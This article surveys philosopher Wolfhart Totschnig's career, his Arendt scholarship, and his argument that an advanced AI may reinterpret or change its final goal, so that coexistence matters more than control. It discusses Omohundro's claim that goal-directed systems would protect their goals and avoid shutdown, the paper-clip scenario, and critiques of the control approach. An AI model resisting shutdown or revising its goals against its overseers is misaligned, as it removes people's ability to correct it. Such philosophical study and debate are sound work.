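# Wolfhart Totschnig: academic career and philosophical work on politics and artificial intelligence

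## Education, academic posts and the turn to artificial intelligence

Wolfhart Totschnig is an associate professor at the Institute of Philosophy of Universidad Diego Portales in Santiago, Chile. He works on political philosophy, contemporary European philosophy and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. His earlier papers are mostly about Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist. Since 2017 he has also argued that an advanced AI may revise the goal its makers gave it, and that humanity's problem with a superintelligence will be how to live peacefully alongside it.

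A superintelligence is an intelligence far more capable than human beings. A general AI (often shortened to AGI) is an AI that, like a human being, develops a general understanding of the world, including itself. A chess program is not a general AI because it has no understanding of anything beyond the board, including the computer it runs on. "General" therefore refers to the breadth of an AI's understanding, and "super" to its level. Many writers expect a general AI to lead to a superintelligence. The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic reason in 1965, arguing that a machine more capable than its designers could design a better machine than they could, which could in turn design an even better one.

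Most of those who take the prospect of a future superintelligence seriously think the main task is to ensure that it does what its makers want. In an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, Totschnig calls this view, the control approach, "probably mistaken" and "potentially counterproductive". He thinks it rests on doubtful assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and he fears that it might bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

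### Degrees and posts

Totschnig received a master's degree in musicology and philosophy from the Universität Wien in 2003 and a doctorate in philosophy from Northwestern University in the United States in 2012. In his dissertation, he examined the distinction between the ordinary and the extraordinary in Arendt's thought. According to his faculty page, he extended that work in several directions within political and European philosophy for some years afterwards.

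Totschnig's early article "Bodies and Their Effects" (2013) stands apart from this work. It addresses two puzzles about the ancient Stoics. They held that only bodies can act or be acted upon, yet they included things without bodies, the "incorporeals", in their system. Their account of causation is equally strange. Totschnig argued that the two accounts explain each other, and that understanding what the Stoics meant by a cause makes it clear why they needed incorporeals.

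Totschnig has also directed the Master in Contemporary Thought at Universidad Diego Portales. Instituto de Filosofía UDP's *Noticias* lists an interview with him as the new director, in which he singled out the programme's strong international component. The headline is undated but comes shortly before the first items on the coronavirus, so he probably took over early in 2020. Rocío Garcés succeeded him about a year later. Pablo Pulgar Moya is now the director and Totschnig remains an associate professor, according to the institute's current staff list, Instituto de Filosofía UDP's *Faculty*.

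### The turn to artificial intelligence

Totschnig names two research projects on his faculty page. One continues the older work and concerns the principles that make a person who he or she is, in the work of Arendt, the French philosopher Alain Badiou and the American moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard. The other is titled "The political problems of artificial intelligence".

He describes AI there as one of two lines of research that he "recently" began, and he links four names to it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the idea of a technological Singularity, a point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to foresee. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity as its descendants. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expects people to merge with their machines. Nick Bostrom, the only professional philosopher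 of the four, treats superintelligence as a threat to humanity's survival. Their expectations differ considerably, but all four are convinced that machines will match and then overtake human beings, and that most of human life will change as a result.

Totschnig's second new line of research concerns evolution. It covers the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis that universes reproduce and so undergo something like natural selection, and the theory of memes, which holds that ideas and habits spread from mind to mind much as genes spread through a population. This line has been less productive than his work on AI. He has lectured on the subject, but none of the eleven papers listed on PhilPeople is about it.

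Totschnig submitted his first paper on AI, "The problem of superintelligence: Political, not technological", to the journal *AI & Society* in February 2017. The web sources in its reference list have access dates from March 2016 onwards, so he was reading for it by the spring of 2016. His main publications on Arendt's notion of natality and on the philosophy of the event had not yet appeared, so his work on AI overlapped with this other work from the start.

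Totschnig gives no reason on his faculty page for taking up AI. His interest may have grown out of his years of work on the difference between ordinary occurrences and events that break with the past, since proponents of the Singularity describe it as the greatest such break. However, the reference list of his first AI paper does not support this explanation. It includes Thomas Hobbes, Immanuel Kant and works of science fiction, but nothing by Arendt. Any continuity between the two bodies of work has to be found in the arguments themselves.

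Totschnig's public lectures in the Cátedra Dotti, a series held by the Instituto de Filosofía UDP in memory of the philosopher Jorge Eugenio Dotti, also show the shift. The order of the institute's headlines suggests that he gave one a year from 2018 to 2022. The first two were in his older field, covering recent European philosophy and then the "death and rebirth of the subject", the dispute over whether human beings are the source of their own thoughts and actions. In 2020 he asked where artificial intelligence is going. He spoke in 2021 on the evolution of universes, genes and memes, and in 2022 on what will happen when people become immortal.

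Totschnig nevertheless continued his earlier work alongside his work on AI. Of his seven papers listed on PhilPeople from 2019 or later, four concern AI or the technological transformation of human beings: the paper on superintelligence (in print 2019), one on whether an AI could choose its own goal (2020), one on cyborgs (2022) and one on immortality (2022). The other three, from 2019, 2023 and 2025, draw on Arendt.

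### The 2022 course

In *Problemas políticos de la inteligencia artificial*, Totschnig (2022) set out the plan of a course he taught to master's and doctoral students in three-hour evening sessions in August 2022. It is the most compact statement of how he sees the field. He starts by asking what will happen when machines become as intelligent as human beings, and how people should prepare for this now. He writes that until fairly recently such questions were treated as fiction, perhaps entertaining but not worth serious thought. He credits Vinge's 1993 essay "The coming technological Singularity" with changing that.

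He then contrasts the course with what he considers the dominant attitude in the debate, which is to see a technological problem where he sees a political one. He attributes this attitude to Bostrom, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos. Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear that humanity will lose control of its machines, whereas Domingos is confident that it will not. Totschnig still groups them together because, in his view, they all take control to be what matters.

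What would a political problem be, by contrast? Totschnig gives three examples:

1. conflicts among human beings over who gets the benefits of new technologies, AI in particular;
2. conflicts among human beings over how to respond to an AI equivalent to a human being, should one come to exist;
3. the problem of establishing a form of peaceful coexistence with such an AI.

Only the last of these problems involves an AI as a party. The first would arise even if AI never became more than a valuable tool. A defender of the control approach could accept it, since people would still have to decide whom a perfectly obedient machine should obey and who should profit. The second is also compatible with control but makes it harder to achieve, because people who disagree about whether to build, restrain or welcome an AI are unlikely to agree on how to keep it in check. Totschnig departs from the control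 approach on the third, since seeking coexistence with an AI presupposes that it will have aims of its own rather than simply do as it is told.

The course also sets a lower threshold than his first AI paper. It concerns an AI equivalent to a human being rather than a superintelligence, so the political problems begin earlier.

The eleven sessions ran from 1 to 25 August. After an opening lecture in the Cátedra Dotti (probably the one on immortality, which the institute announced at about that time) and a short history of AI, the students read Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a test, the "imitation game". A machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person. The following sessions covered four positions on the arrival of human-level AI, starting with Vinge's on the Singularity.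 Two evenings were on Kurzweil, one on AI as an extension of ourselves and one on the idea that it will turn human beings into gods. The next reading was by the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, for whom the cyborg, part organism and part machine, upsets old oppositions such as that between nature and culture. Two evenings on Bostrom followed, the first on AI as a risk to humanity's existence and the second on how to control it. The last reading was a chapter by Domingos on the human future with AI.

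The readings therefore covered the control approach thoroughly, through texts by its own advocates, but covered the political approach much less. None of the six required authors is a political philosopher in the usual sense, although Haraway's manifesto is a political text. Even the optional readings included nothing by Hobbes, Kant or Arendt, though they did include Totschnig's own paper on superintelligence. The rest of the political analysis had to come from the class discussions, which he led with prepared questions, and from the students' essays.

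The optional list includes the well-known sceptics Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Roger Penrose, who in different ways denied that a computer could have a mind by running a program. It also includes Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear of what they might evolve into, and an article by Robert Geraci on the religious character of people's hopes for AI. The rest of the list is fifteen films and television episodes, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to a documentary about the Go-playing program AlphaGo. One of them, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, is about a defence computer that joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes command of both countries' missiles.

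A final essay of at most 3,200 words counted for 40 per cent of the grade, the largest share. Totschnig required students to go beyond summary by offering a doubt, an objection, an extension or a comparison. He also asked them to write so that a reader unfamiliar with the texts could follow.

### Cyborgs and immortality

Totschnig returns to Haraway's cyborg in "Am I a Cyborg? Are You?", one of the two papers he published in the same year. He observes that writers use the word in surprisingly different ways and distinguishes four. Some, including the philosophers Andy Clark and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, hold that human beings are cyborgs and always have been. Haraway and the anthropologist Amber Case use the term for what is peculiar to humanity in the present era. A third group, in which he places Moe and Sandler as well as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who experimented with electronic implants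 in his own arm, reserves it for certain forms of human existence today. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who introduced the word in 1960, used it for a future possibility.

The questions in the title therefore have four answers. Everyone who has ever lived is a cyborg in Clark's sense of the word, and everyone alive now is one in Haraway's. It depends on the person in Warwick's sense. Nobody was a cyborg in the original sense when the word was coined, and perhaps nobody is yet.

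Totschnig's main finding is that all four uses can be traced to a single conception of human beings and technology, in which the mixing of human and machine is a gradual process that began long ago and is still going on. He explains how the uses diverge from it and then asks which is the most plausible or useful. If the process really is gradual, the four parties can agree on every fact about who uses which device, and since when, and still disagree about the word. The choice between the uses then depends on the word's purpose. Applying it to every human being who ever lived makes a point about human nature, but doesn't distinguish a person with a flint knife from one with a brain implant. That difference is sharply marked if the word is reserved for the future, but then there is no name for the person with the implant.

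The other paper, "What will happen when we become immortal?", appeared in *The Philosophical Forum*. According to Totschnig's abstract on PhilPeople, many researchers are looking for a treatment that would halt or even reverse the ageing of the human body, and the hope that they will succeed fairly soon is gaining ground among academics and lay people. Recipients of the treatment would be "potentially immortal", meaning that they would no longer die of old age but could still die in an accident. Totschnig asks how the discovery would affect political and social institutions and practices.

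This is the same kind of question as the one that opens the course on AI. In both cases Totschnig grants a technical success for the sake of argument and asks how it would change the way people live together. In both, he begins with "when" and later switches to "if". Because the paper's question is conditional, a critic who doubts that medicine will ever stop ageing has not refuted anything in it, and can only say that there are more urgent things to think about. The question is also political, since inheritance, life imprisonment and appointment for life, for example, all presuppose that people will die at a more or less predictable age.

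In a 2025 article in the journal *Telos*, Totschnig returns to Arendt and asks whether people with the power to transform themselves could use it to destroy that power. He looks for the answer in her analysis of totalitarianism.

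## Work on Hannah Arendt, events and political action

In his dissertation, *Extraordinary Moments, Extraordinary Endeavors*, Totschnig contrasts the ordinary with the extraordinary in two ways. He distinguishes normality from events, meaning occurrences that break with the past. He also distinguishes two kinds of human conduct, behaviour and action.

Arendt moved to the United States in 1941. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she owes her reputation mainly to *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), about the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, and *The Human Condition* (1958), about labour, work and action. In her vocabulary, people behave when they follow the customs and rules of their day, and act when they start something new in a situation that would otherwise run its usual course. She calls the ability to act the capacity to begin and thinks only human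 beings have it.

Arendt's prime example of action is a revolution. In *Arendt's Notion of Natality*, Totschnig (2017) adds smaller examples of his own, such as speaking up against the prevailing opinion at a meeting or stopping to intervene when one sees police abuse. He notes that action is still rare, because people mostly do what is usual.

### Is anything entirely new?

In "What is an Event?" (2017), Totschnig raises a challenge to the first distinction, between normality and event, which he describes in the abstract on PhilPeople as prominent in Martin Heidegger, Arendt, Jacques Derrida and Badiou. The challenge comes from Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher who wrote about repetition and difference. Every occurrence seems to repeat the past in some ways and depart from it in others, so perhaps nothing is entirely ordinary or entirely extraordinary. No two journeys to work are exactly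 alike, for example, and the French revolutionaries abolished the monarchy but modelled themselves on the Roman republic and kept much of the old regime's centralized administration.

This threatens some theories of the event more than others. Diefenbach's *In No-one's Time* (2014) explains that, for Badiou, an event has no ground in what already exists, and a subject has to verify it afterwards. Such a theory has little room for something that is only partly an event. Deleuze thinks of events in terms of intensity, which allows for degrees.

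A defender of the distinction could say that the difference is one of degree, and that a revolution departs from the past much further than an election does. This keeps both terms but gives up the sharp line between them. The defender could instead say that the distinction was never about resemblance to the past. Someone who speaks up at a meeting may use familiar words and old arguments and still prevent the meeting from going the way everyone expected. This second reply fits Totschnig's description of action in the natality paper, published the same year, where what matters is that a person interrupts a process. But what counts as an interruption depends on how one describes the process. A strike interrupts a factory's routine, but it can also be described as following the usual course of strikes, so the Deleuzian can raise the challenge again.

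Deleuze had already influenced Totschnig's work on the Stoics by leading him to the historian Émile Bréhier's thesis that the Stoics' incorporeals are effects of bodies. Totschnig (2013) defends this thesis with partly new arguments in *Bodies and Their Effects*. On this view, when a knife cuts flesh, the knife and the flesh are both bodies and both causes, while the effects, "cutting" and "being cut", are incorporeal and cannot cause anything further.

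### Birth and the capacity to begin

Arendt claims in all her major works that the capacity to begin is rooted in natality, the condition of having been born, but she never fully explains how. On the last page she wrote, she admitted that the argument was "somehow opaque".

Some readers think that by natality Arendt means biological birth. The historian Martin Jay complained that natality ties action to the rhythms of nature, which Arendt usually looked down on. Vatter (2006), in *Natality and biopolitics in Hannah Arendt*, welcomes the connection. In his view, Arendt was looking for something in life itself that resists the totalitarian attempt to dominate life completely.

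Totschnig replies with a passage from the chapter on labour in *The Human Condition*, where Arendt writes that nature knows neither birth nor death "as we understand them". Birth in her sense is the arrival of a unique individual in a human world. He adds that the biological reading makes her contradict her own opposition between life and action, and that one should not accuse a thinker of inconsistency if a consistent reading is available. His reply depends mostly on this second argument, because Vatter already regards the opposition as a lapse on Arendt's part and could say the same of the passage.

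For Arendt, people make themselves unique through what they say and do, rather than through physical traits such as fingerprints. Their uniqueness therefore depends on their capacity to begin something. This makes her argument seem circular: people can begin something because each birth is a new beginning, and each birth is a new beginning because the newborn will be able to begin something.

Many commentators avoid the circle by treating "natality" as another name for the capacity to begin, with birth as a metaphor. Totschnig held this view in his dissertation but retracts it in the paper. If the two terms mean the same thing, saying that one is rooted in the other is empty, and Arendt would hardly have repeated an empty claim in book after book.

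Totschnig's own reading starts from Arendt's word "newcomers". Every child enters what Arendt calls the web of human relationships. The parents have to form a relationship with the child, which changes their relationships with each other, with the grandparents and with their friends. Later the child makes friends at the playground, and the parents get to know other parents. Totschnig counts each new relationship as a small new beginning, and therefore as action. The child has to act to find a place in the world, and other people have to act in response.

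This shows that birth leads to action, but Arendt makes the stronger claim that birth is the source of the capacity to act. Totschnig explains this claim by arguing that a capacity owes its existence, at least in part, to whatever makes it necessary. Without the constant arrival of newcomers, the capacity to begin would probably wither. Society would settle into a permanent form, and politics as Arendt understands it would end.

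Lewis and Sandra Hinchman had objected to the idea that newcomers bring novelty. They argued that communities start to socialize children immediately, so birth permits innovation but hardly guarantees it. They conceded that socialization rarely succeeds completely. Totschnig thinks Arendt would say that it never does, and he cites her remark that even political terror cannot make people permanently predictable. This only partly answers the Hinchmans' objection, because a child can be unpredictable without starting anything new.

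Totschnig's broad use of "action" also creates a problem. If every new friendship or apprenticeship is an action, then action is common, but he began by saying that it is rare. Many of these relationships also follow custom closely. If only the unconventional ones count as action, a child can find a place in the world without acting, so birth no longer makes action necessary.

Totschnig's criticism of another interpreter, Nathan Van Camp, raises a further doubt about Totschnig's own account. Van Camp traces action to the helplessness of human infants, who need a group's protection. Totschnig objects that bees and ants also depend on a group but manage without action. His own account also relies on a need, and a need may keep a capacity in use without explaining how anyone came to have it.

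### What guides an actor who cannot foresee the results

Nobody can know where an action will lead, because other people respond to it in their own ways. In "Unpredictable yet Guided" (2019), Totschnig asks what can then motivate and guide the person who acts. A goal seems a poor guide if the person cannot know whether the action will achieve it.

Totschnig finds the solution in Arendt's notion of a principle, a guiding idea such as justice, equality or honour. A principle is more general than a goal, which is a specific state of affairs, and people can put a principle into practice in many ways.

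The Montgomery bus boycott illustrates the difference. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped using the city's buses after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. Their leaders at first asked for courteous treatment, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and seating in order of arrival, with Black passengers still filling the bus from the back. The city refused. Early in 1956, lawyers challenged bus segregation itself in federal court, and they won in the Supreme Court by the end of the year.

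Nobody could have foreseen this course of events. If the boycott pursued a goal, the goal changed along the way, and in the first week the city could have given the boycotters everything they then wanted. If the boycott was instead guided by the idea of equality, the original demands and the lawsuit were both attempts to realize that idea, and the lawsuit went further.

Totschnig argues that the distinction affects how actors see what they are doing and how they treat others. For example, someone with a fixed goal has reason to regard an ally's new proposal as a distraction, whereas someone committed to equality can welcome it as another way of serving that principle.

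However, principles cannot replace goals entirely. The boycotters had to get people to work, so they organized car pools with routes and timetables. Having a principle also does not make an action good, since defenders of segregation could appeal to honour. Totschnig also says that political action "is – or should be" guided by principles, but these are different claims. If it only should be, principles do not explain what moves people who act out of anger or ambition, so the puzzle remains for them.

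It is also hard to see how anyone could consult a principle for guidance before acting, since Arendt writes that a principle becomes fully manifest only in the action itself. Muldoon (2016), in *Arendtian Principles*, argues that principles work through examples and that an action contains and exemplifies a more general principle. People who come later could then learn from Montgomery what equality requires without having a definition of it, but this is less helpful to those who act first.

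### Government by councils

Arendt hoped that a system of councils would give people a permanent opportunity to act, which revolutions provide only briefly. In "Arendt's argument for the council system" (2014), Totschnig describes a structure based on local councils that are open to all citizens. These councils send delegates to councils for larger areas, which send delegates further up. The structure looks like a pyramid, but the "higher" councils have no command over the "lower" ones and depend on them for their existence. Arendt never set out the system so neatly, and Totschnig distilled it from her accounts of the councils that sprang up in modern revolutions.

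Even readers who admire Arendt have dismissed this idea. Margaret Canovan called it "a curiously unrealistic commitment" and Albrecht Wellmer "a naiveté". Totschnig first replies that the idea follows from some of her most central concepts. Freedom, for Arendt, means taking part in government, so a constitution that merely protects people from tyranny does not yet make them free. "Public happiness" is the happiness people find in taking part. She also distinguishes interests, which a representative can look after, from opinions, which people form by discussing matters with one another. Elections give most citizens little opportunity for such participation or discussion, since voters choose among candidates whom party leaders have largely selected.

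This shows that Arendt was consistent, but it leaves open whether councils would work. A critic who thinks they wouldn't can conclude that her idea of freedom is too demanding.

Totschnig also addresses the feasibility of the council system. He points out that Richard Bernstein, who called it "not viable", gave no argument. He argues that citizens would not need to be experts, because the councils would settle political questions and leave administration to specialists. In his view, Arendt did not provide a detailed plan because she meant to inspire people and because the councils should develop in their own way. This fits her view of action, but the charge of naivety is hard to refute without a detailed plan to examine.

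The division between politics and administration is controversial. Arendt thought the workers' councils of the twentieth century had made a fatal mistake by trying to run the factories. *Hannah Arendt, the Council System and Contemporary Political Theory* objects that her separation of the social from the political distorted important aspects of the council movement's history, though it credits her with showing that participation has value apart from its results. Totschnig largely accepts the division, but says the case for councils does not depend on it. The councils would decide for themselves which matters are political, so they might decide to run the factories after all, as Arendt warned against.

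Another objection is that people who attend would have more power than those who stay home. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Lost Treasure of Arendt's Council System* (2013) reports that Muldoon, who has also defended the councils, does not consider this a major drawback.

The political theorist Jeffrey Isaac read Arendt as wanting councils to supplement parliament, and *The Council System as Arendt's Alternative Proposal to the Exclusivity of Representation* likewise argues that she wanted to complement the present system. Totschnig thinks she wanted to replace it. Her essay on the Hungarian revolution supports his reading, since she calls councils "the only democratic alternative we know to the party system".

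In an earlier version of the paper, *How to Reconcile Participation and Representation*, Totschnig (2012) applied the argument to deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should have a greater part in public discussion. If party politics works from the top down and deliberation from the bottom up, and the two cannot coexist, then reformers cannot make parliamentary democracy more deliberative without changing its basic framework.

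In the 2014 article, Totschnig cites the Green parties of Germany and Austria as evidence that parties and councils are incompatible. They set out in the 1980s to give ordinary members more say, but abandoned the attempt and now operate much like other parties. A sceptic could instead conclude that broad participation is difficult to sustain even among enthusiasts. The example does not settle which explanation is right, because the Greens were trying to run a party and sustain broad participation at the same time.

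### A subject made up of several people

In *The Rebirth of the Subject*, an article in *Anuario Filosófico*, Totschnig (2023) asks who acts when people act together. He approaches this question through the "death of the subject", a topic on which he had already lectured. Michel Foucault gave this name to the attack that he, Louis Althusser and others made on the traditional notion of the subject in the second half of the twentieth century. They argued in different ways that social forces make people into the subjects they are.

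Totschnig argues that Arendt and Badiou were meanwhile developing a conception of the subject that survives the attack. For both, a subject consists of several individuals united by a principle. In Montgomery, the subject would be the boycotters together, united by their commitment to equality.

This removes part of the problem, because no single boycotter has to be the independent source of the boycott. But a follower of Foucault could ask where the principle came from, since people learn what equality means from the same society that shapes them in other ways. Totschnig's best reply is probably that principles are open-ended. The boycotters adopted a familiar idea, and over the year they came to demand more in its name than they had at the start.

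His account also excludes some groups that seem to act. *The question of plurality and universal affirmation*, another comparison of Arendt and Badiou, is about whether protesters need only oppose the same thing or must also affirm something in common. Totschnig's view is that they need a shared principle, so a crowd that agrees only on getting rid of a president would not be a subject in his sense, even if it succeeded.

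## The argument that an advanced AI may change its final goal

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its lane and speed, but it does not choose its goal of transporting people. Philosophers usually mean more by the word. For Immanuel Kant, to be autonomous is to give oneself the law. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) uses "full autonomy" for the capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action. He argues that an AI could have this capacity in principle, not that anyone can build such an AI today.

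Totschnig's notion of full autonomy is looser than Kant's. Kant thought that reason gives every rational being the same moral law, so someone who lived only to make paper clips would not be autonomous in his sense, however freely they had chosen to do so. Full autonomy in Totschnig's sense does not guarantee good behaviour. He ends an extended abstract from 2019, also called *Fully autonomous AI*, by asking which law a fully autonomous AI would give itself, and how confident people can be that it would include respect for human beings.

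### The finality argument

Most writers on the long-term risks of AI deny that an AI could be fully autonomous. Totschnig traces their reason to works by Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom and Domingos, and calls it the finality argument. It concerns an agent's final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake and by which it judges all its other goals. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal and judges every possible action by how well it serves that goal.
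2. Changing the final goal is itself an action, so the agent judges it by the goal it has now.
3. Whatever the goal is, the agent is less likely to achieve it after giving it up.
4. A rational agent does not reduce its chances of achieving its final goal.
5. Therefore, a rational agent never changes its final goal.

Suppose an AI wants there to be as many paper clips as possible. It can make ten today and ten tomorrow, or make ten today and then switch to wanting cakes. The first plan produces twenty paper clips and the second only ten, so by its present standard the first is better, and it keeps its goal. A shorter version of the argument is that a reason to change the final goal would have to come from a higher goal, and by definition there isn't one.

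Yudkowsky stated the argument in 2001, and Omohundro arrived at it through economics in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, Omohundro thought that any efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Bostrom repeated the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He illustrated its consequences with the paper clip scenario, in which an AI with the goal of making paper clips improves itself until it is a superintelligence, keeps its goal throughout, and turns the whole universe, including people, into paper clips.

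Bostrom and others also find hope in the finality argument, because it implies that if people could give an AI the goal of serving humanity, it would serve humanity forever. This is why they put so much effort into finding the right goal.

Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It implies that there could be a superintelligent AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. According to the finality argument, an AI that starts with this goal will keep it.

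### Two objections that Totschnig considers inconclusive

People sometimes give up what they have lived for. After decades in politics, an activist may abandon the cause and devote herself to her family. If people can do this, perhaps machines can too. Defenders of the finality argument reply that such changes result from a defect. They argue that evolution left human beings with a jumble of instincts and social influences, none of which always prevails. In their view, the activist never had a truly final goal, but a properly programmed AI would. Totschnig thinks this reply is probably right in some cases, but not in all.

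Totschnig then considers whether the ability to reconsider one's final goal is a mark of intelligence. A person who wanted to turn everything into office supplies would seem mad. Bostrom agrees, but he and Yudkowsky warn against assuming that an AI would think as people do. An AI might value as consistency what people call obstinacy. Totschnig accepts the warning but finds it hard to apply, because people really know only human intelligence and so cannot easily tell which of its features any intelligence would share.

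The claim that an AI's mind would be more orderly than a human's has become less convincing since 2020. Today's leading models learn from huge amounts of human writing. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the values in these texts are too varied to reduce to a single utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. If a model inherits this variety, the finality argument doesn't apply to it, for the same reason it doesn't apply to people. This doesn't show that the model can reflect on its goals, and further training could still make it more single-minded.

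### What a goal means to the agent

Totschnig's own objection is to the finality argument's assumption that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes about the world. He argues that a goal depends on the agent's beliefs for both its meaning and its validity.

His main example of the dependence on meaning comes from the philosopher Steve Petersen. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether an AI would count staples as paper clips, or clips twenty nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. He also asks about objects that look exactly like paper clips but that nobody could ever use, because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into more of them. An AI that decided that such objects don't count would have a reason to leave at least some of the universe alone.

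The scenario then becomes less threatening, but perhaps not by much. A usable paper clip requires paper and someone or something to clip it, but the AI could manufacture both the paper and robots to do the clipping, and would not need human beings.

Petersen mentions that the makers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes in precise technical terms, without saying what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on other terms. The official definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and the definitions of these refer to further things. The whole vocabulary rests on scientific theories, which could turn out to be wrong.

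Totschnig compares the result to a goal phrased in terms of phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things gave off, or the aether, which physicists thought carried light. For example, an old instruction to keep the air in a mine free of phlogiston makes no sense if read as its authors understood it, because phlogiston does not exist. One could instead ask what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Totschnig likens this choice to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution, and thinks that either way the outcome would differ significantly from what the authors intended.

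But an AI's new understanding of its goal need not differ much from the old one. The mining instruction was presumably meant to give miners air they could breathe, and a modern engineer could provide it. Scientists have redefined the metre more than once, but a machine that made wires two centimetres long would have had no reason to change their length. Totschnig admits that he can only speculate about how far an AI's understanding of its goal would shift. He expects a large shift because human worldviews have varied so much, and an AI's could be stranger than any of them.

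### Is reinterpreting a goal the same as choosing one?

A defender of the finality argument could accept all this and say that the AI still has the same goal in name. Totschnig answers that an AI that works out for itself what its goal means is, for all practical purposes, deciding what its goal will be, so he considers it fully autonomous.

This inference seems hasty. A judge who interprets a law in a way that surprises everyone is still trying to get the law right, whereas a legislator can repeal it. An AI that finds an unexpected meaning in "serve humanity" is more like the judge. Its makers cannot predict what it will do, which is a problem for them, but being unpredictable is different from choosing one's own goal.

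Petersen's paper contains a better defence. He starts from a dilemma he names after David Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from a standard it already accepts, and that standard then looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by looking for the version that fits best with its other beliefs and aims. When Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money, one could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hard to separate from working out what to want. The same may be true of "serve humanity", though it is less plausible for a goal as specific as a certain number of metal objects.

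Petersen drew a more hopeful conclusion than Totschnig. He argued that an AI seeking coherence would take its designers' purposes into account, and eventually everyone else's. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis doubts that full autonomy requires a change of final goal. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, Dennis (2020) imagines an AI whose fixed purpose is the good of humanity. It makes paper clips until there are enough and then turns to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous, although Totschnig could answer that it never chose to serve humanity. Dennis also argues that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner, and that an AI that cannot predict all the effects of its actions might change its goal by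 accident. This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would never change its final goal, but it doesn't show that an AI could do so autonomously.

### Whether the agent considers its goal valid

Totschnig calls the other part of his objection "incontrovertible". He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are and know that a goal gets its force from some value or principle it serves. People make paper clips to keep documents together, for example, and would stop if nobody used paper. Without such a basis, a goal is "irrelevant and moot". A general AI would therefore adopt only a goal that seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.

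Totschnig's account of Arendt's principles has the same structure, although he does not mention her in the paper. But the Montgomery boycotters were already committed to equality when they revised their demands, whereas an AI whose only final goal is to make paper clips has no principle on which to base a revision of that goal.

This is close to the main reply from defenders of orthogonality. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that an AI could know that its goal was morally bad and still have no motive to change it. It might even write excellent papers on ethics. Dung compares the AI to a footballer who wants their team to win and so has a reason not to let this goal change, since they might then join the other side.

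Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it. Dung replies that, on this view, an AI with no such motive would not be making sincere moral judgements, but it could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paper clips.

Totschnig could answer that his argument is not specifically about morality, and that an agent that sees no basis of any kind for its goal has lost its reason to pursue it. However, this assumes that the agent needed a reason. It pursues its final goal for its own sake, so there may be no further reason to lose. Also, if the goal of making paper clips needs a basis in some value, that value would seem to need a basis too. The demand for a basis has to stop somewhere, and it is unclear why it could stop at a value but not at the goal itself.

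Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give Totschnig some support. They argue that the standard case for existential risk uses two notions of intelligence. A superintelligence is supposed to be generally more intelligent than human beings, which would include being better at reflecting on goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about skill in achieving goals. If they are right, nobody can simply assume that a superintelligence could not question its goal. Dung accepts that it probably could, and denies only that it would want to act on the result.

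On The Ethics Blog, Pär Segerdahl objects to Totschnig's whole way of arguing. Segerdahl agrees that the familiar scenarios project today's narrow machines onto the future, but thinks that Totschnig instead projects a flattering image of human beings as creatures who examine and revise their final goals. The criticism is fair when applied to one step of the argument. It is reasonable to expect a general AI to understand what justification is, but being bothered by the lack of it is a human reaction, and Totschnig does not show that an AI would share it. Bostrom's perfectly single-minded agent is also an idealization, though, so the criticism does not favour Bostrom's position.

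### Four views of where values come from

Which goal an AI would consider valid depends on the source of normativity, which is whatever makes values and reasons binding on an agent. Philosophers hold four main views about what this source is. In his first paper on AI, Totschnig argued that one should expect an AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is correct, and he relies on that argument here.

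On the objectivist view, values are part of the world, so an AI that learned enough about the world would find them. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2015), every rational agent wants knowledge, whatever its goals, and a superintelligence in search of it might discover a cosmic purpose that transformed its desires. But the discovery would change the AI's goals only if the AI cared about what it found. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and only 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. In a passage reproduced in *the domain of orthogonality*, Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would move any fully rational agent, an AI could be superb at planning and prediction without being fully rational in that sense.

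On the Kantian view, values come from reason, and an AI would find them by reflecting on what it is committed to as a rational agent. Korsgaard defends a version of this view. Petersen cites a counterexample by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. If such a person could exist, so could an equally coherent paper clip maker.

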